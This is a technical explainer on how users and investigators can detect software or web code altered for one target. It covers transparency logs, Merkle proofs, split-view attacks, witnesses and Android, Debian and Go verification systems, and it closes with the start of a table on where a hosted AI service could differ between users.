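A web application's code can change every time the user opens the page, so a server could send one person altered code in the morning and the normal version that afternoon. To catch this by comparing copies by hand, the user would have to save the page's scripts during the attack, and someone with an unrelated account would have to save theirs at about the same time.

Even then, many differences between users' code would be innocent. Educated Guesswork notes that websites personalise pages, test several versions at once and sometimes release changes as soon as a programmer makes them. Many pages also load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and the website has little control over those scripts.

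Meißner, Kargl and Erb (2021), in *WAIT*, proposed making the browser check the code on every load. Their system, Web Application Integrity Transparency, works like this:

1. The developer lists the hash of every script in the application's main page, and adds a policy that forbids the browser from running any other code. Changing a script changes its hash, which changes the main page, so the hash of that one page covers all the code.
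2. The developer signs the main page's hash and submits it to a public log. The log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The web server sends this promise along with the page.
4. A browser extension checks the policy, the hashes and the promise. If any of them fails, it shows a warning and doesn't run the application.

An insider could still alter the application for one user, but would first have to publish the altered version where researchers could find it. The promise can have an expiry date, and the log can reject a new version until the old promise expires. This prevents a developer from having two valid versions in the log at once and choosing which users get each one.

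Meißner and colleagues tested a prototype on a small note-taking application, loading it 1,000 times with the extension and 1,000 times without. The extension increased the average loading time by 69%, from 415 to 702 milliseconds. It slowed only the first load, not later use of the application.

WAIT works only for applications that give all users the same code, which rules out many ordinary websites. It also can't stop a company from publishing a malicious version for everybody. The extension records which applications use WAIT, so it will detect if the promise later disappears. But it has no record the first time a browser visits an application, so an attacker could send that browser altered code without the promise.

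Meta has gone further than other messaging companies in deploying something similar. Its browser extension Code Verify, released in 2022, checks the web code of WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger against a record held by the network company Cloudflare. It protects only people who install it, and only on those services.

Cloudflare's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* introduced Web Application Integrity, Consistency, and Transparency (WAICT), a more general system meant for any website. Browser makers, cloud companies and developers of encrypted messaging are developing it together. If a website opts in and then sends code that nobody has logged publicly, a check built into the browser rejects the code, according to Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026).

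WAICT was still experimental in mid-2026. Mozilla had put an early prototype in Firefox Nightly, a test version of the browser, where users had to turn it on themselves. Its demonstration site included an encrypted video-calling application. In June, Huigens (2026), who works at the encrypted email company Proton, described WAICT's specifications as drafts. About two months after it was created, an entry in Firefox's public task list, tschuster, in *[meta] Web Application Integrity, Consistency, and Transparency (WAICT)*, depended on 12 other unfinished tasks. In a talk that year, Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues (2026), from Meta, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Proton and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, called end-to-end encrypted messaging in a browser "currently impossible" because users can neither prevent a malicious server from sending bad code nor detect it later.

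### Identical files that behave differently

All these checks compare code, but a program's behaviour also depends on the data it receives. Even WAIT lets an application fetch content specific to each user after loading, as long as that content includes no code.

A file that is identical for everyone can still single out certain users if it contains a hidden condition, like the list of network adapters in the altered ASUS program. A remote setting can do the same. When they start up, many programs check the publisher's server to see which features to turn on. Suppose a messaging app has an ordinary feature that backs up conversations to the company's servers. The company could switch it on for a single account without changing the app, so every hash would still match. A program can also download an extra module later, as happened to selected DAEMON Tools users.

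An investigator who finds matching files but still suspects targeting should capture three kinds of evidence while the program runs:

- The settings it receives, including the server's full replies and any copies it saves on the machine, with the time of each.
- The modules it loads, with their locations and hashes. These can include plug-ins, scripts and libraries that were not in the original installer.
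- Its network requests, with the address, time, size and the program that made each one. Encryption usually hides the contents from anyone recording traffic outside the machine, so the investigator may have to record the settings from inside the program.

To see what is unusual, the investigator can repeat the capture on a second machine, running the identical file with an unrelated account, and compare the replies. Some differences will have ordinary causes, such as feature tests. If a setting looks suspicious, copying it to the second machine may reproduce the behaviour.

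If a program acts only under hidden conditions, the test computer has to imitate the suspect machine more closely. It may need the same network adapter address, computer name, language and installed programs. Otherwise somebody has to take the file apart and look for the condition in the code. A test run that shows nothing suspicious isn't evidence that the program contains no such condition.

### A worked example with 500 machines

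Suppose a company has 500 Windows laptops, all with version 7.4.1 of the same PDF reader. Its inventory software collects the hash of the reader's main program file from each laptop. The hash is the same on 499 laptops but different on one, which belongs to a lawyer in the Warsaw office.

The 499 laptops got the program from a server inside the company, so their copies all come from a single download. If an attacker had targeted the company as a whole, the lawyer might have the only genuine version. To tell which version was altered, the investigator needs to compare both with copies from outside the company.

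The investigator first saves the lawyer's program file, the installer and the updater's records, and computes the hashes on a separate computer. The records show that the lawyer's laptop updated itself directly from the publisher while she was travelling. The program file has a valid signature and the right version number. Her edition is in Polish, while the other 499 are in English.

The language could explain the difference, but so far that is a guess. The investigator asks two people in different countries, neither connected to the company, to download and install both editions of version 7.4.1 and send back the hashes of the main program file.

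Suppose the strangers' Polish copies match the lawyer's and their English copies match the other 499. The investigator would then judge the file benign, because strangers got the same one just by choosing Polish. If the lawyer had reason to suspect targeting, such as a sensitive case, the investigator would still capture her program's settings, modules and network requests.

Suppose instead that the two outside Polish copies match each other but not the lawyer's. The investigator unpacks the lawyer's installer and one of the outside copies. The text and images are the same, but one library differs, and the lawyer's version of it contains code that contacts an unfamiliar web address. The company's network records show that the lawyer's laptop has contacted that address every morning since the update and that none of the other 499 laptops ever has.

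This is suspicious, but the publisher might have made the lawyer a special build, perhaps to fix a crash. The investigator phones the publisher, using a number from an old contract rather than one in the program. If the publisher recognises the hash, it should be able to explain what the library does, and the lawyer should remember reporting a problem. If she doesn't, or if the explanation doesn't account for the daily connections, the file remains suspicious.

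If the publisher has no record of the build, a targeted update becomes the best explanation, although the file alone can't show who was responsible.

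## Checking an installed copy against a public log

To check the lawyer's copy of the PDF reader, the investigator had to find two strangers willing to download the same edition. A transparency log can make this unnecessary. The log is a public list of hashes, designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed, and the publisher adds the hash of every release to it. Users can check whether they received an ordinary release by computing the hash of their own copy and looking for it in the log.

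If an attacker leaves the altered file out of the public log, the target's check will fail. If they add it, the check will succeed, but the file's hash will stay public, and somebody may ask what it belongs to. The log therefore exposes an attack only if the target runs the check or somebody reads the log's entries.

### Proving that an entry is on the list

A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets a user check one entry without downloading all the others. Suppose a log has eight entries. The log's server computes a hash of each one, H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together. Repeating this leaves a single top hash, R:

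```
                    R
            /               \
        H1234               H5678
       /     \             /     \
     H12     H34         H56     H78
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

Changing one character of entry 3 would change H3, and therefore H34, H1234 and R. The log publishes a signed checkpoint containing R and the number of entries, which commits the log to the whole list.

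Suppose a user's file should be entry 3. The user can compute H3 from their own copy, and the server sends an inclusion proof consisting of H4, H12 and H5678. These are the siblings of the hashes on the way from H3 to the top. The user does the rest:

1. Hash H3 and H4 together to get H34.
2. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
3. Hash H1234 and H5678 together, and compare the result with R in the checkpoint.

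If they match, the entry is on the list that the log signed. The user doesn't have to trust the server that sent the three hashes, because nobody knows a practical way to find false hashes that would produce the same R.

Adding a level to the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 32 megabytes.

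An inclusion proof shows that an entry was in the log at a single moment. A dishonest operator could add an entry for an altered file, let the target check it, and delete it before anybody else looked. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only adds to an older one, so the operator could not produce a valid proof between a version that contained the entry and a later one that didn't.

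Suppose the user saved a checkpoint when the log above had only six entries, so its top hash was the hash of H1234 and H56. After entries 7 and 8 arrive, the server sends H1234, H56 and H78. The user hashes the first two together, which must give the old top hash. They then hash H56 with H78 to get H5678, and hash H1234 with H5678, which must give the new R. If both results match, the first six entries haven't changed, because both calculations use the same H1234 and H56. If the operator had deleted entry 3, no set of hashes would fit both checkpoints.

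Neither proof rules out a split view, in which the log shows one user a different list from everyone else's and keeps each list consistent with its earlier versions.

### Google's logs for Android

Google's first log, started in October 2021 (The Hacker News, 2026), records the official operating system images for Pixel phones. In May 2026 Google added two more logs. One covers its own Android apps, including Google Play services, a background program that many other apps rely on. The other covers Mainline modules, parts of the operating system that Google can update separately and that run with more privileges than ordinary apps.

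According to Google, each entry in the app log has four lines: the SHA-256 hash of an APK, a label for the type of hash, the app's package name and its version number. Entries for Mainline modules have the same format, but the file can also be an APEX, a format for system components. Entries don't record how many people should receive the file or what it does.

Google uses Play services as the example in its instructions for checking a phone. The check requires a computer and a cable, and goes as follows:

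1. Turn on USB debugging on the phone and connect it to the computer. Ask the phone where it stores the files of the package com.google.android.gms. In Google's example it lists 11 files, a base APK and ten smaller ones for things such as maps, English text and the phone's screen.
2. Copy all 11 files to the computer.
3. Read the package name and version number from each file. In the example, the version number is 260834035.
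4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file.
5. For one file, write the hash, the label "SHA256(APK)", the package name and the version number on four lines of a text file, in the same format as a log entry. The text must end with a line break, or it won't match the entry exactly.
6. Build Google's verifier program from its published source code and run it on the text file. It fetches the checkpoint and the relevant parts of the tree and checks whether the entry is included.
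7. Repeat for the other ten files.

The verifier prints "OK. inclusion check success!" if the log includes the entry and "FAILURE" if it doesn't. A separate tool, Uraniborg, automates this check for every package on the phone and lists each one as "true" or "false".

The seventh step is easy to skip, but an attacker needs to alter only one file. Even if the base APK passes the check, any of the ten other files could contain the change.

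The log also makes device-specific files much easier to check, because each file has its own entry. A person with an unusual phone can check all of their files without comparing them with another user's copies.

A "FAILURE" can have an innocent cause, such as a typo in the text file. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026) notes that apps last updated before 1 May 2026 aren't in the log. Google replaced the first version of the log in the third quarter of 2026 and says it keeps the old one available for checking historical entries. An investigator should also check the old log before treating an older file as suspicious.

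### Would a "one-off" version be detectable?

Google says that if a Google-signed app released after 1 May 2026 isn't on the ledger, the company did not intend to release it. It also says that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version "will be detectable".

The claim is strongest against someone who has stolen the signing key. Publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so the thief can sign an altered version of Play services but can't add it to the log without breaking into a second system. If the target runs the check on an uncompromised phone, the unlogged version will fail it.

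But the logs cover only part of the phone and don't include apps from other developers, although a Google engineer, Billy Lau, told Help Net Security that the company was working on this. Some app repositories keep their own logs. IzzyOnDroid's *Binary Transparency Logs* says that its log lets users verify that an APK "wasn't specifically tailored for you", but that the git repository used for the log is an imperfect way to prevent later changes.

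Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* explains that the module log covers updates delivered through Google Play. It leaves out preinstalled modules because the Pixel log already covers them. That reason holds only for Pixels, since Google's logs have no equivalent record of the original system on other brands of phone. Owners of those phones can check Google's apps and the updated modules, but they may not be able to verify the software underneath.

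An unlogged app can also go unnoticed if nobody who receives it runs the check. Google's instructions describe a check that a person runs from a computer, and they don't mention any mechanism that would stop a phone from installing an unlogged app. If 12 people out of a million receive an unlogged version and a random one in 1,000 users ever runs the check, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is about 1.2%. The chance is much higher if the targets have reason to be suspicious, so the log mainly helps people who already think somebody may be targeting them.

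The check also has the same weakness as Signal's check, because the phone supplies the files. If an altered operating system supplied the genuine Play services files, every hash would match an entry in the log.

In May 2026, Google announced a partial answer to this, an Android 17 feature meant to verify that a phone is running an official and widely distributed build of the system, starting with Pixels (Liderman 2026, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*). Android Authority tried a preview in June, before the feature had launched (*Here's your most detailed look yet at how Android 17 OS verification*, 2026). The user opens a web page on a second device that they already trust and scans a code with the phone they want to check. The second device then displays details of the phone's software, including a boot hash to compare with the one on the phone. The preview also showed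 a warning that the build was "not widely used", which was correct because the phone was running a test version.

That warning could be useful against a targeted system image, which would have very few users. But the feature can expose an altered system only if that system cannot control the part of the phone that reports the hash. The feature also relies on Google's own analysis of the phone, so it may help against an outsider who has modified the phone but gives much less assurance to somebody who suspects Google.

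Such a person also faces the problem that Google can add entries to its own log. According to Lau, the company separates writing code from building and signing it, so that no single employee can publish a file alone. But if the company chose to make a version for one user, or a legal order required it to, it could log that version like any other, and the user's check would print "OK".

### Somebody has to read the list

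When an altered release made for selected users appears in the log, the defence is a monitor, a party that reads every entry and looks for releases that shouldn't exist. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to a shop's security camera that nobody watches. The recording may help explain a theft afterwards but won't stop the thief from leaving.

A monitor has to download the whole log, because an ordinary search service can leave out an entry without anybody being able to tell. The first version of Google's app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it. Google split the text into two files because of a 200-mebibyte limit on file size. The second file holds less than 5% of the entries, so the whole list can't be much larger than 200 mebibytes and would fit easily on a phone.

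Judging whether an entry is legitimate is harder. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026), a paper about packaged server software, describes how an organisation can do this for its own releases. A monitor reports each new signing event, and the organisation checks its internal records to decide whether an authorised person was responsible. If not, it can revoke the key, stop using the affected software and warn its customers. Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums, considers this useful even if no user ever checks a file, because the publisher learns from an unexpected entry that somebody has compromised its signing system.

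An outsider doesn't have those internal records. In Google's log, all the pieces of an app share a package name and version number, and the entries don't show which piece each hash belongs to. A version of Play services will have many entries, for different screens, languages and processors. An extra entry for a piece made for one person would look the same. The log doesn't contain the files either, so an outsider can't use it to read the code in a suspicious file.

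Outside monitors could collect hashes from volunteers' phones and look for log entries that match none of them. This might narrow the search, but the log's 1.8 million entries probably include a great many genuine files for rare combinations of settings. Google invites independent parties to check that entries are only ever added to the log, which they can do well. But Google still largely decides whether a particular entry should be there, which doesn't help a user who suspects Google of adding it.

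### A log that outsiders can audit

Linux distributions can give monitors much more to check, because their source code is public. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, by Benjamin Hof and Georg Carle of the Technical University of Munich, describes a log designed to do this for Debian.

Debian's package manager, APT, already relies on a chain of hashes. A signed release file contains the hashes of several indexes, which contain the hashes of all the packages. In the 2017 design, Debian's central archive submits the release file, the indexes and the packages' source code to the log. The log returns a signed promise to include them, which the archive distributes with the update. APT then requests an inclusion proof for the release file and a consistency proof from the largest tree it has seen before. One inclusion proof is enough for every package, because the release file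 determines all their hashes. The process is automatic and requires no extra work from users or package maintainers.

Monitors read each new release file and apply a set of rules:

- All the indexes and source packages that it lists must be in the log.
- Every installable package must have corresponding source code.
- If a package has changed, its version number must have gone up. Otherwise two users could have the same version number and different files.
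- A maintainer with permission to change the package must have signed its source code.
- Rebuilding the source must produce the same package, which works only for packages with reproducible builds.

#### The hidden version attack

An attacker can satisfy all the logging requirements and still deliver an altered update to one person, in what Hof and Carle call a hidden version attack. Suppose everybody has version 1.2.0 of a package. The attacker prepares a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0, and logs both correctly. When the victim's computer asks for updates, the archive offers it 1.2.1. Immediately afterwards, the archive offers 1.3.0 to everyone else.

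Suppose an attacker adds an altered release, 1.2.1, to the log and offers it only to the victim. The victim's check succeeds because 1.2.1 is in the log. Other users go straight from 1.2.0 to 1.3.0 and are unlikely ever to see 1.2.1. An honest maintainer watching the log would notice a release they hadn't made, but a maintainer who was part of the attack would not report it.

The attack depends on releasing the two versions in quick succession, so the proposed defence is to make that easy to notice. Debian could publish release files on a fixed schedule, or monitors could raise an alarm when two updates to a package come unusually close together. An attacker who used a scheduled slot would have to keep the malicious release from reaching any other user until the next slot.

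Hof and Carle's test data contain 3,010 release files over 784 days, nearly four a day, so a fixed schedule at that rate would leave only about six hours between them. An alarm for quick updates could be set off by legitimate ones, since a maintainer may have good reason to replace a faulty security fix within an hour of releasing it.

After an alarm, though, investigators can rebuild the package from its source code. If the result doesn't match the package, the archive is responsible. If it does match, any backdoor must be in the source, and they can look for it by comparing version 1.2.1 with 1.2.0 line by line. The signature on the source identifies the maintainer. An investigator who finds an unexplained hash in Google's log has no source code or maintainer's signature to examine.

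#### What it costs, and how often it raises false alarms

Hof and Carle tested the design by replaying Debian updates from April 2015 to June 2017. For each release, the user's computer received an average of 2.9 kilobytes for the inclusion proof and 2.6 for the consistency proof, too little for an ordinary user to notice. The hashes in an inclusion proof for the final log, which had about 270,000 entries, take up only around 600 bytes, so much of the traffic must have been overhead such as setting up the secure connection.

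The database took up 443 megabytes, and the source packages needed another 396 gigabytes. A monitor took about 20 seconds to read each release and more than 80 seconds to check that all the release's files were in the log. These times don't include rebuilding packages.

The number of alarms was less encouraging. Only 1,717 of the 3,010 releases followed the rule about version numbers. The other 43% broke it at least once, and some did so thousands of times. At almost any time, several hundred packages also lacked matching source code. Hof and Carle treat these irregularities as bugs in Debian's release process, not as attacks, and conclude that the process would have to become stricter before such irregularities could serve as security alerts. People would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm for nearly every second release, and they could mistake a real attack for another bug.

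### Software that refuses unlogged code

The Debian design was a prototype, but programmers using Go, a language developed at Google, have used a public log called the checksum database by default since 2019. Go programs depend on modules, pieces of code by other people that the go command downloads from sites such as GitHub. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) defines a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". Someone looking for a targeted version wants to know whether a download meets this definition.

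Before the checksum database existed, Go recorded a module's hash when a programmer first downloaded it and checked later downloads against that record. This caught later changes, but if somebody had altered the first download, Go recorded the altered copy's hash as correct. Now the go command looks up the hash of each new module version in the database's public log. If nobody has requested that version before, the database downloads it independently and adds its hash. The module's author doesn't have to submit anything or manage a signing key.

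If an attacker who controls the site hosting a module sends altered code to one programmer, the code's hash won't match the database's entry and the go command will stop. It also stops if the database can't supply an entry. Cox and Valsorda insisted on this because an attacker could otherwise block the connection to the database and make every module appear genuine. The go command also stores the latest checkpoint and won't build the program if a later one is inconsistent with it. *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) announced that these checks would be the default from Go version 1.13, although programmers can turn them off and have to exempt private modules.

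Anybody can also check Go's entries for conflicts. Each module version should have exactly one hash, so two different hashes for the same version would be evidence of an error or an attack. transparency.dev describes a program that anyone can run to copy the whole log and search it for these conflicts. This check wouldn't work for Google's apps, because one version has many legitimate hashes.

| | Google's Android logs | Hof and Carle's Debian design | Go's checksum database |
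|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries? | Google | Debian's central archive | The database, when somebody first requests a module version |
| Who checks the user's copy? | The user, with a computer and Google's tools | APT, automatically | The go command, automatically |
| What happens if there is no entry? | The verifier prints "FAILURE", if somebody runs it. | APT's check of the release fails. | The go command stops, unless the programmer has exempted the module or turned off the check. |
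| What can an outside monitor judge? | Whether Google has only added entries | Whether packages match their source, who signed them, and whether versions and timing look normal | Whether any module version has more than one hash |

Automatic refusal protects targets who would never run the check themselves, but a hidden version could still pass Go's checks. A malicious author could reveal the version number 1.2.1 to only one programmer. When that programmer requested the version, the database would download it and record a single hash, so the check would succeed and a search for duplicates would find nothing. Cox and Valsorda suggest a service that would notify authors of new versions of their own modules. This could expose an intruder on the author's hosting site, but it wouldn't help against a malicious author, who would already know about the extra version.

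## Making sure the log is the same for everyone

A hidden version still leaves an entry in the public log, where somebody may eventually notice it. A dishonest log operator can keep the entry out of the public log by maintaining a separate copy of the log for the target.

Take a log with eight entries. Both copies have the same first seven. In the public copy, entry 8 is the hash of an ordinary release. In the target's copy, it is the hash of an altered file. Asterisks mark the hashes that differ:

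```
   Public checkpoint              Target's checkpoint
   size 8, top hash R             size 8, top hash R*

          R                              R*
       /     \                        /     \
   H1234    H5678                 H1234    H5678*
            /   \                          /   \
          H56   H78                      H56   H78*
                /  \                           /  \
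              H7    H8                       H7    H8*
```

The operator signs both checkpoints and sends the target an inclusion proof consisting of H7, H56 and H1234. The target computes H8* from the altered file, then H78*, H5678* and finally R*, which matches the signed checkpoint. The proof is valid because the altered file is on the list that the target received.

A consistency proof doesn't help either. If the target saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, both copies of the log extend it correctly. But no valid proof can connect R* to any later public checkpoint, so the operator must keep the target on the private branch from then on. Comparing checkpoints even once with someone on the public branch would expose the split.

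### Exchanging checkpoints

A checkpoint is short enough to send in a text message. If two people have checkpoints of the same size, they can compare the top hashes. If the sizes differ, they need a consistency proof from the smaller to the larger. A missing proof might result from a server fault, but two signed checkpoints with the same size and different hashes show that somebody with the log's key signed two versions.

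Software can exchange checkpoints automatically, a practice engineers call gossip. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) argue in *Contour* that gossip is a poor defence for software updates. It usually detects a split only after the user has accepted the file, and by then the altered update may have turned gossip off. An attacker who controls the target's internet connection can also block the messages. In one proposed protocol for web certificates, each device kept a limited pool of items to share and eventually dropped old ones, so an attacker only had to block the exchange until the device dropped the evidence.

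Hof and Carle, in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, also object that a newly installed Debian computer would need a list of reliable monitors to exchange checkpoints with. They think Debian would have to run those monitors itself, although the monitors are supposed to hold Debian to account.

These objections are weaker for a person who makes the comparison by hand, before installing the file and over an unrelated connection, but most users will never do that.

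### Witnesses and how many signatures to require

A witness compares checkpoints on the users' behalf. It stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. The log operator can send the signatures with the checkpoint, so the user's software can check them without contacting the witnesses.

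Witnesses don't judge the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the listed firmware is legitimate. One witness can therefore serve many different logs, but somebody still has to monitor the entries.

A single witness could help the operator by signing both branches, so the user's software should require signatures from several. Suppose there are n witnesses and a checkpoint needs k signatures. To maintain a split view, the operator needs k signatures on the public checkpoint and k on the target's, or 2k altogether. There are only n witnesses, so the number that signed both is at least

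2k − n.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so every witness that signed both must be dishonest. If 2k is no larger than n, the formula gives zero or less, and the operator can show the two branches to separate groups of honest witnesses.

With a threshold of 8 out of 15, the two checkpoints need 16 signatures, so the operator needs only one dishonest witness to sign both. The operator shows the public branch to seven honest witnesses and the private branch to the other seven. With a threshold of 11 out of 15, the checkpoints need 22 signatures, so the operator needs seven dishonest witnesses. The other eight can be honest, with four signing each branch.

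This calculation assumes that monitors also require k signatures from the same list of witnesses. If monitors accept unsigned checkpoints, the operator can show the witnesses only the private branch. The target's checkpoint would then have genuine signatures from honest witnesses, while the monitors read a different branch.

A higher threshold makes the log easier to interrupt. If fewer than k witnesses respond, the operator can't publish a new checkpoint that users will accept, and an urgent security fix has to wait. The last column below assumes that each witness is available 90% of the time and that they fail independently:

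| Signatures required, out of 15 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline | Expected time without enough witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 18 minutes a year |
| 11 | 7 | 4 | 4.6 days a year |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | 67 days a year |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 290 days a year |

Dishonest witnesses can also cause an interruption by refusing to sign. With a threshold of 11, any five of them could stop the log.

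*CHAINIAC*, a design for software updates (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), sets the threshold k so that f faulty witnesses can neither stop the log nor split it. To keep working without f of its n witnesses, the log can require at most n − f signatures. Putting k = n − f into the formula shows that a split needs n − 2f dishonest witnesses. This has to be more than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With 15 witnesses, f can be at most four, which gives a threshold of 11.

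The formula also treats every witness as a separate party. The ArmoredWitness network consists of 15 small devices held by different custodians, but according to transparency.dev, one team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. If that team could make all the devices sign two branches, a threshold of 11 would be no better than a threshold of one. The devices run open-source software with reproducible builds and its own firmware log, so an altered version would be harder to hide. Still, somebody who suspects Google would want witnesses from other organisations.

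Legal orders are a similar problem. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* considers what would happen if a government required several witness operators in its country to comply with one. A list of witnesses therefore gives more protection if fewer than 2k − n of them are in any one country.

### Recording one log's checkpoints in another

Hof and Carle doubted that Linux distributions would find enough independent organisations to run witnesses. Their alternative makes use of logs that already exist, such as another distribution's. They call it tree root cross logging, and for a Debian update it would work like this:

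1. When Debian's log adds a release, its operator submits the new checkpoint to a second log, run by somebody else.
2. The second log adds the checkpoint as an ordinary entry.
3. The user's computer checks that the release is in Debian's log and that the second log contains a checkpoint covering it. It also checks that each log is consistent with the last version it saw.
4. A monitor reads every entry in the second log, picks out Debian's checkpoints and recomputes each top hash from its own copy of Debian's log.

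In a split view, the target's computer would reject R* unless it was in the second log. If R* was there, the monitor would find a checkpoint signed by Debian whose top hash didn't match Debian's public entries. The second log's operator can't forge such a checkpoint to frame Debian, because it doesn't have Debian's key.

Not every user has to make the extra check. The operator of Debian's log can't tell which users also contact the second log, so an attacker would risk exposure with any target. But Hof and Carle say the system gives no security if both operators cooperate in the deception. Adding more logs helps, because one honest log is enough to reveal the split.

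To check a single log, a computer downloads a few kilobytes and sends 1.3 kilobytes to request the inclusion proof. A second log needs two more proofs, so the traffic would probably about double. Debian could also put ready-made proofs on its download servers. Consistency proofs for 28 releases, about a week's worth, take up about 18 kilobytes.

### Anchoring the log in Bitcoin

Contour uses Bitcoin's public ledger instead of a second log. The ledger is a chain of blocks, and adding a block takes an enormous amount of computation, so making a false chain for one person is very expensive. The publisher collects the hashes of new packages in a tree and puts the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction from a known address. The user's computer keeps a short header for every block and accepts a package only with a proof that links the package's hash to one of those headers. Monitors look up every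 transaction from the publisher's address, so they see the same top hashes as a targeted user.

Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn tested this with Debian's packages. Each transaction was 235 bytes long, however many packages it covered, and cost $4.21 in fees at December 2017 prices. Debian updated its archive four times a day, so the fees came to $16.84 a day. The proof added about 1.3 kilobytes to a package, or 0.1% of the average download. Each computer also had to download 39.8 megabytes of block headers once. Downloading and checking them took just under two minutes.

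A less obvious drawback is delay. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and wallets usually wait for six blocks before they treat a transaction as settled. Under the same rule, an update would be delayed by about an hour.

To create a split view, an attacker could cut the target off from the real Bitcoin network and mine a private set of six blocks. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that doing this within a week would cost $8.3 million. The blocks would arrive 1.4 days apart, which the target's software could easily notice. If it raised an alarm after three hours without a block, the attacker would need $91.8 million. Without isolating the target, the attacker would need more computing power than the whole network, which would cost roughly $2 billion.

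These figures date from December 2017 and overstate the cost of repeated attacks. Nearly all of the $8.3 million is for mining machines, which the attacker could reuse. Against a second target, the six blocks would cost about $95,000 in electricity and $870,000 in lost mining rewards.

Bitcoin also stores only the top hash, not the packages. A publisher could include an altered package in a top hash and never release the file to monitors. The monitors would notice a top hash with no matching files, but would have nothing to examine. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn therefore suggest that independent archives copy everything, which for Debian meant 1.7 terabytes at the start and another 11 gigabytes a day.

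### Checking a release before signing it

An ordinary witness will sign a checkpoint that lists a malicious release, as long as the log only grows. CHAINIAC gives its witnesses more to do:

1. A required number of developers sign the new release.
2. The witnesses check those signatures and make sure that the release follows the last one in the public history, with no competing successor.
3. Some of the witnesses rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the developers' file.
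4. If enough witnesses approve, they produce one collective signature, which is almost as small as an ordinary one.
5. The user's computer rejects any release without it.

An attacker who controls the developers' keys still can't make a secret version, because the witnesses have to approve it and add it to the public history first. A backdoor in the source code could get through, but the source would stay available for anyone to examine.

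Rebuilding packages takes by far the most computing. Nikitin and colleagues found that each witness used between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time on a package. They estimated that a server costing $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. Approving a snapshot of all 52,000 or so packages in Debian's testing branch took only about 20 seconds, because that step doesn't rebuild them. Users' computers downloaded 16% more data when they fetched the latest list of packages.

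Failed rebuilds could be a bigger obstacle. Nikitin and colleagues tried to rebuild 127 packages, 100 of them from those Debian considered reproducible, and 20 produced a different hash from the one Debian had published. CHAINIAC would have blocked those releases until somebody found the reason. Hof and Carle point out that a release also has to wait for the rebuilds to finish on every type of processor. In their own design, monitors rebuild packages after the release, which is faster but lets an altered package reach the target before the monitors have checked it.

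### Public witnesses in 2026

Several organisations run witnesses that any suitable log can apply to use, but in 2026 these were still mostly for testing. In April, Google listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last tests before a full launch. It ran both on a best-effort basis and was still preparing a production version. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warned in March that the witness had "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no staff would be paged if it failed.

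IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page described a similar situation in November. The company had a testing witness and a staging witness, but its production witness was still under construction and had no launch date. Capacity doesn't seem to be the problem, since IPng Networks had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. But a log that needs 11 signatures to publish depends on operators fixing broken witnesses quickly, which operators of best-effort services don't promise to do.

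### What this means for a check of Google's apps

In its instructions for checking an Android app, Google tells users to use a checkpoint that witnesses have signed, and leaves the consistency proofs to those witnesses. But in November 2026 Google still said on that page, in the same words as in August, that it planned to connect the log to a public witness network. An earlier experimental network covered a log called Android Binary Transparency, according to transparency.dev, but that doesn't provide witnesses for the newer app log.

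For now, the message "OK. inclusion check success!" shows that the file is on a list Google signed, but not that other people see the same list. This matters most to someone who suspects Google itself, or an authority with power over it. *System Transparency Logging*, a short proposal for logging signed checksums, calls a log without this kind of outside audit a "trusted third-party".

Users can partly fill the gap by asking someone in another country to repeat the check. The verifier needs only the four lines of text that describe the file, so the user can send those, and the other person doesn't need an Android phone. That person should build the verifier from independently downloaded source code and run it on an unrelated connection. If the altered file is only on the target's private branch, the second check will print "FAILURE".

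Both people should also save the checkpoint they used, which is available at a public web address, according to Google's *log details* page. A "FAILURE" on one side could mean somebody mistyped a line or used an older checkpoint. If the two checkpoints have the same size and valid signatures but different top hashes, neither explains the result, and both people should keep their copies as evidence of a split view.

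## Finding where a hosted model can differ between users

Someone who uses an AI model on the provider's servers never receives a file to hash, so they have nothing to look up in a public log. Before testing anything, an investigator needs to know which parts of the service could have treated the user differently. There are at least seven:

| Place | What can differ | What the user might see | What record would identify it |
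|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Which model answers | A notice, or another model's name in the data that comes with the reply | The requested model, the answering model and the rule that chose it |
| System prompt | The instructions before the user's text | A change in tone or in what the model refuses | The exact text that the model received for that request |
| Stored memory | Notes from the user's earlier conversations | A list of saved memories, or answers that refer to old conversations | The notes included in that request |
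| Adapter or fine-tune | The weights | Only the answers | Hashes of the main weights and the adapter, and the adapter used for that request |
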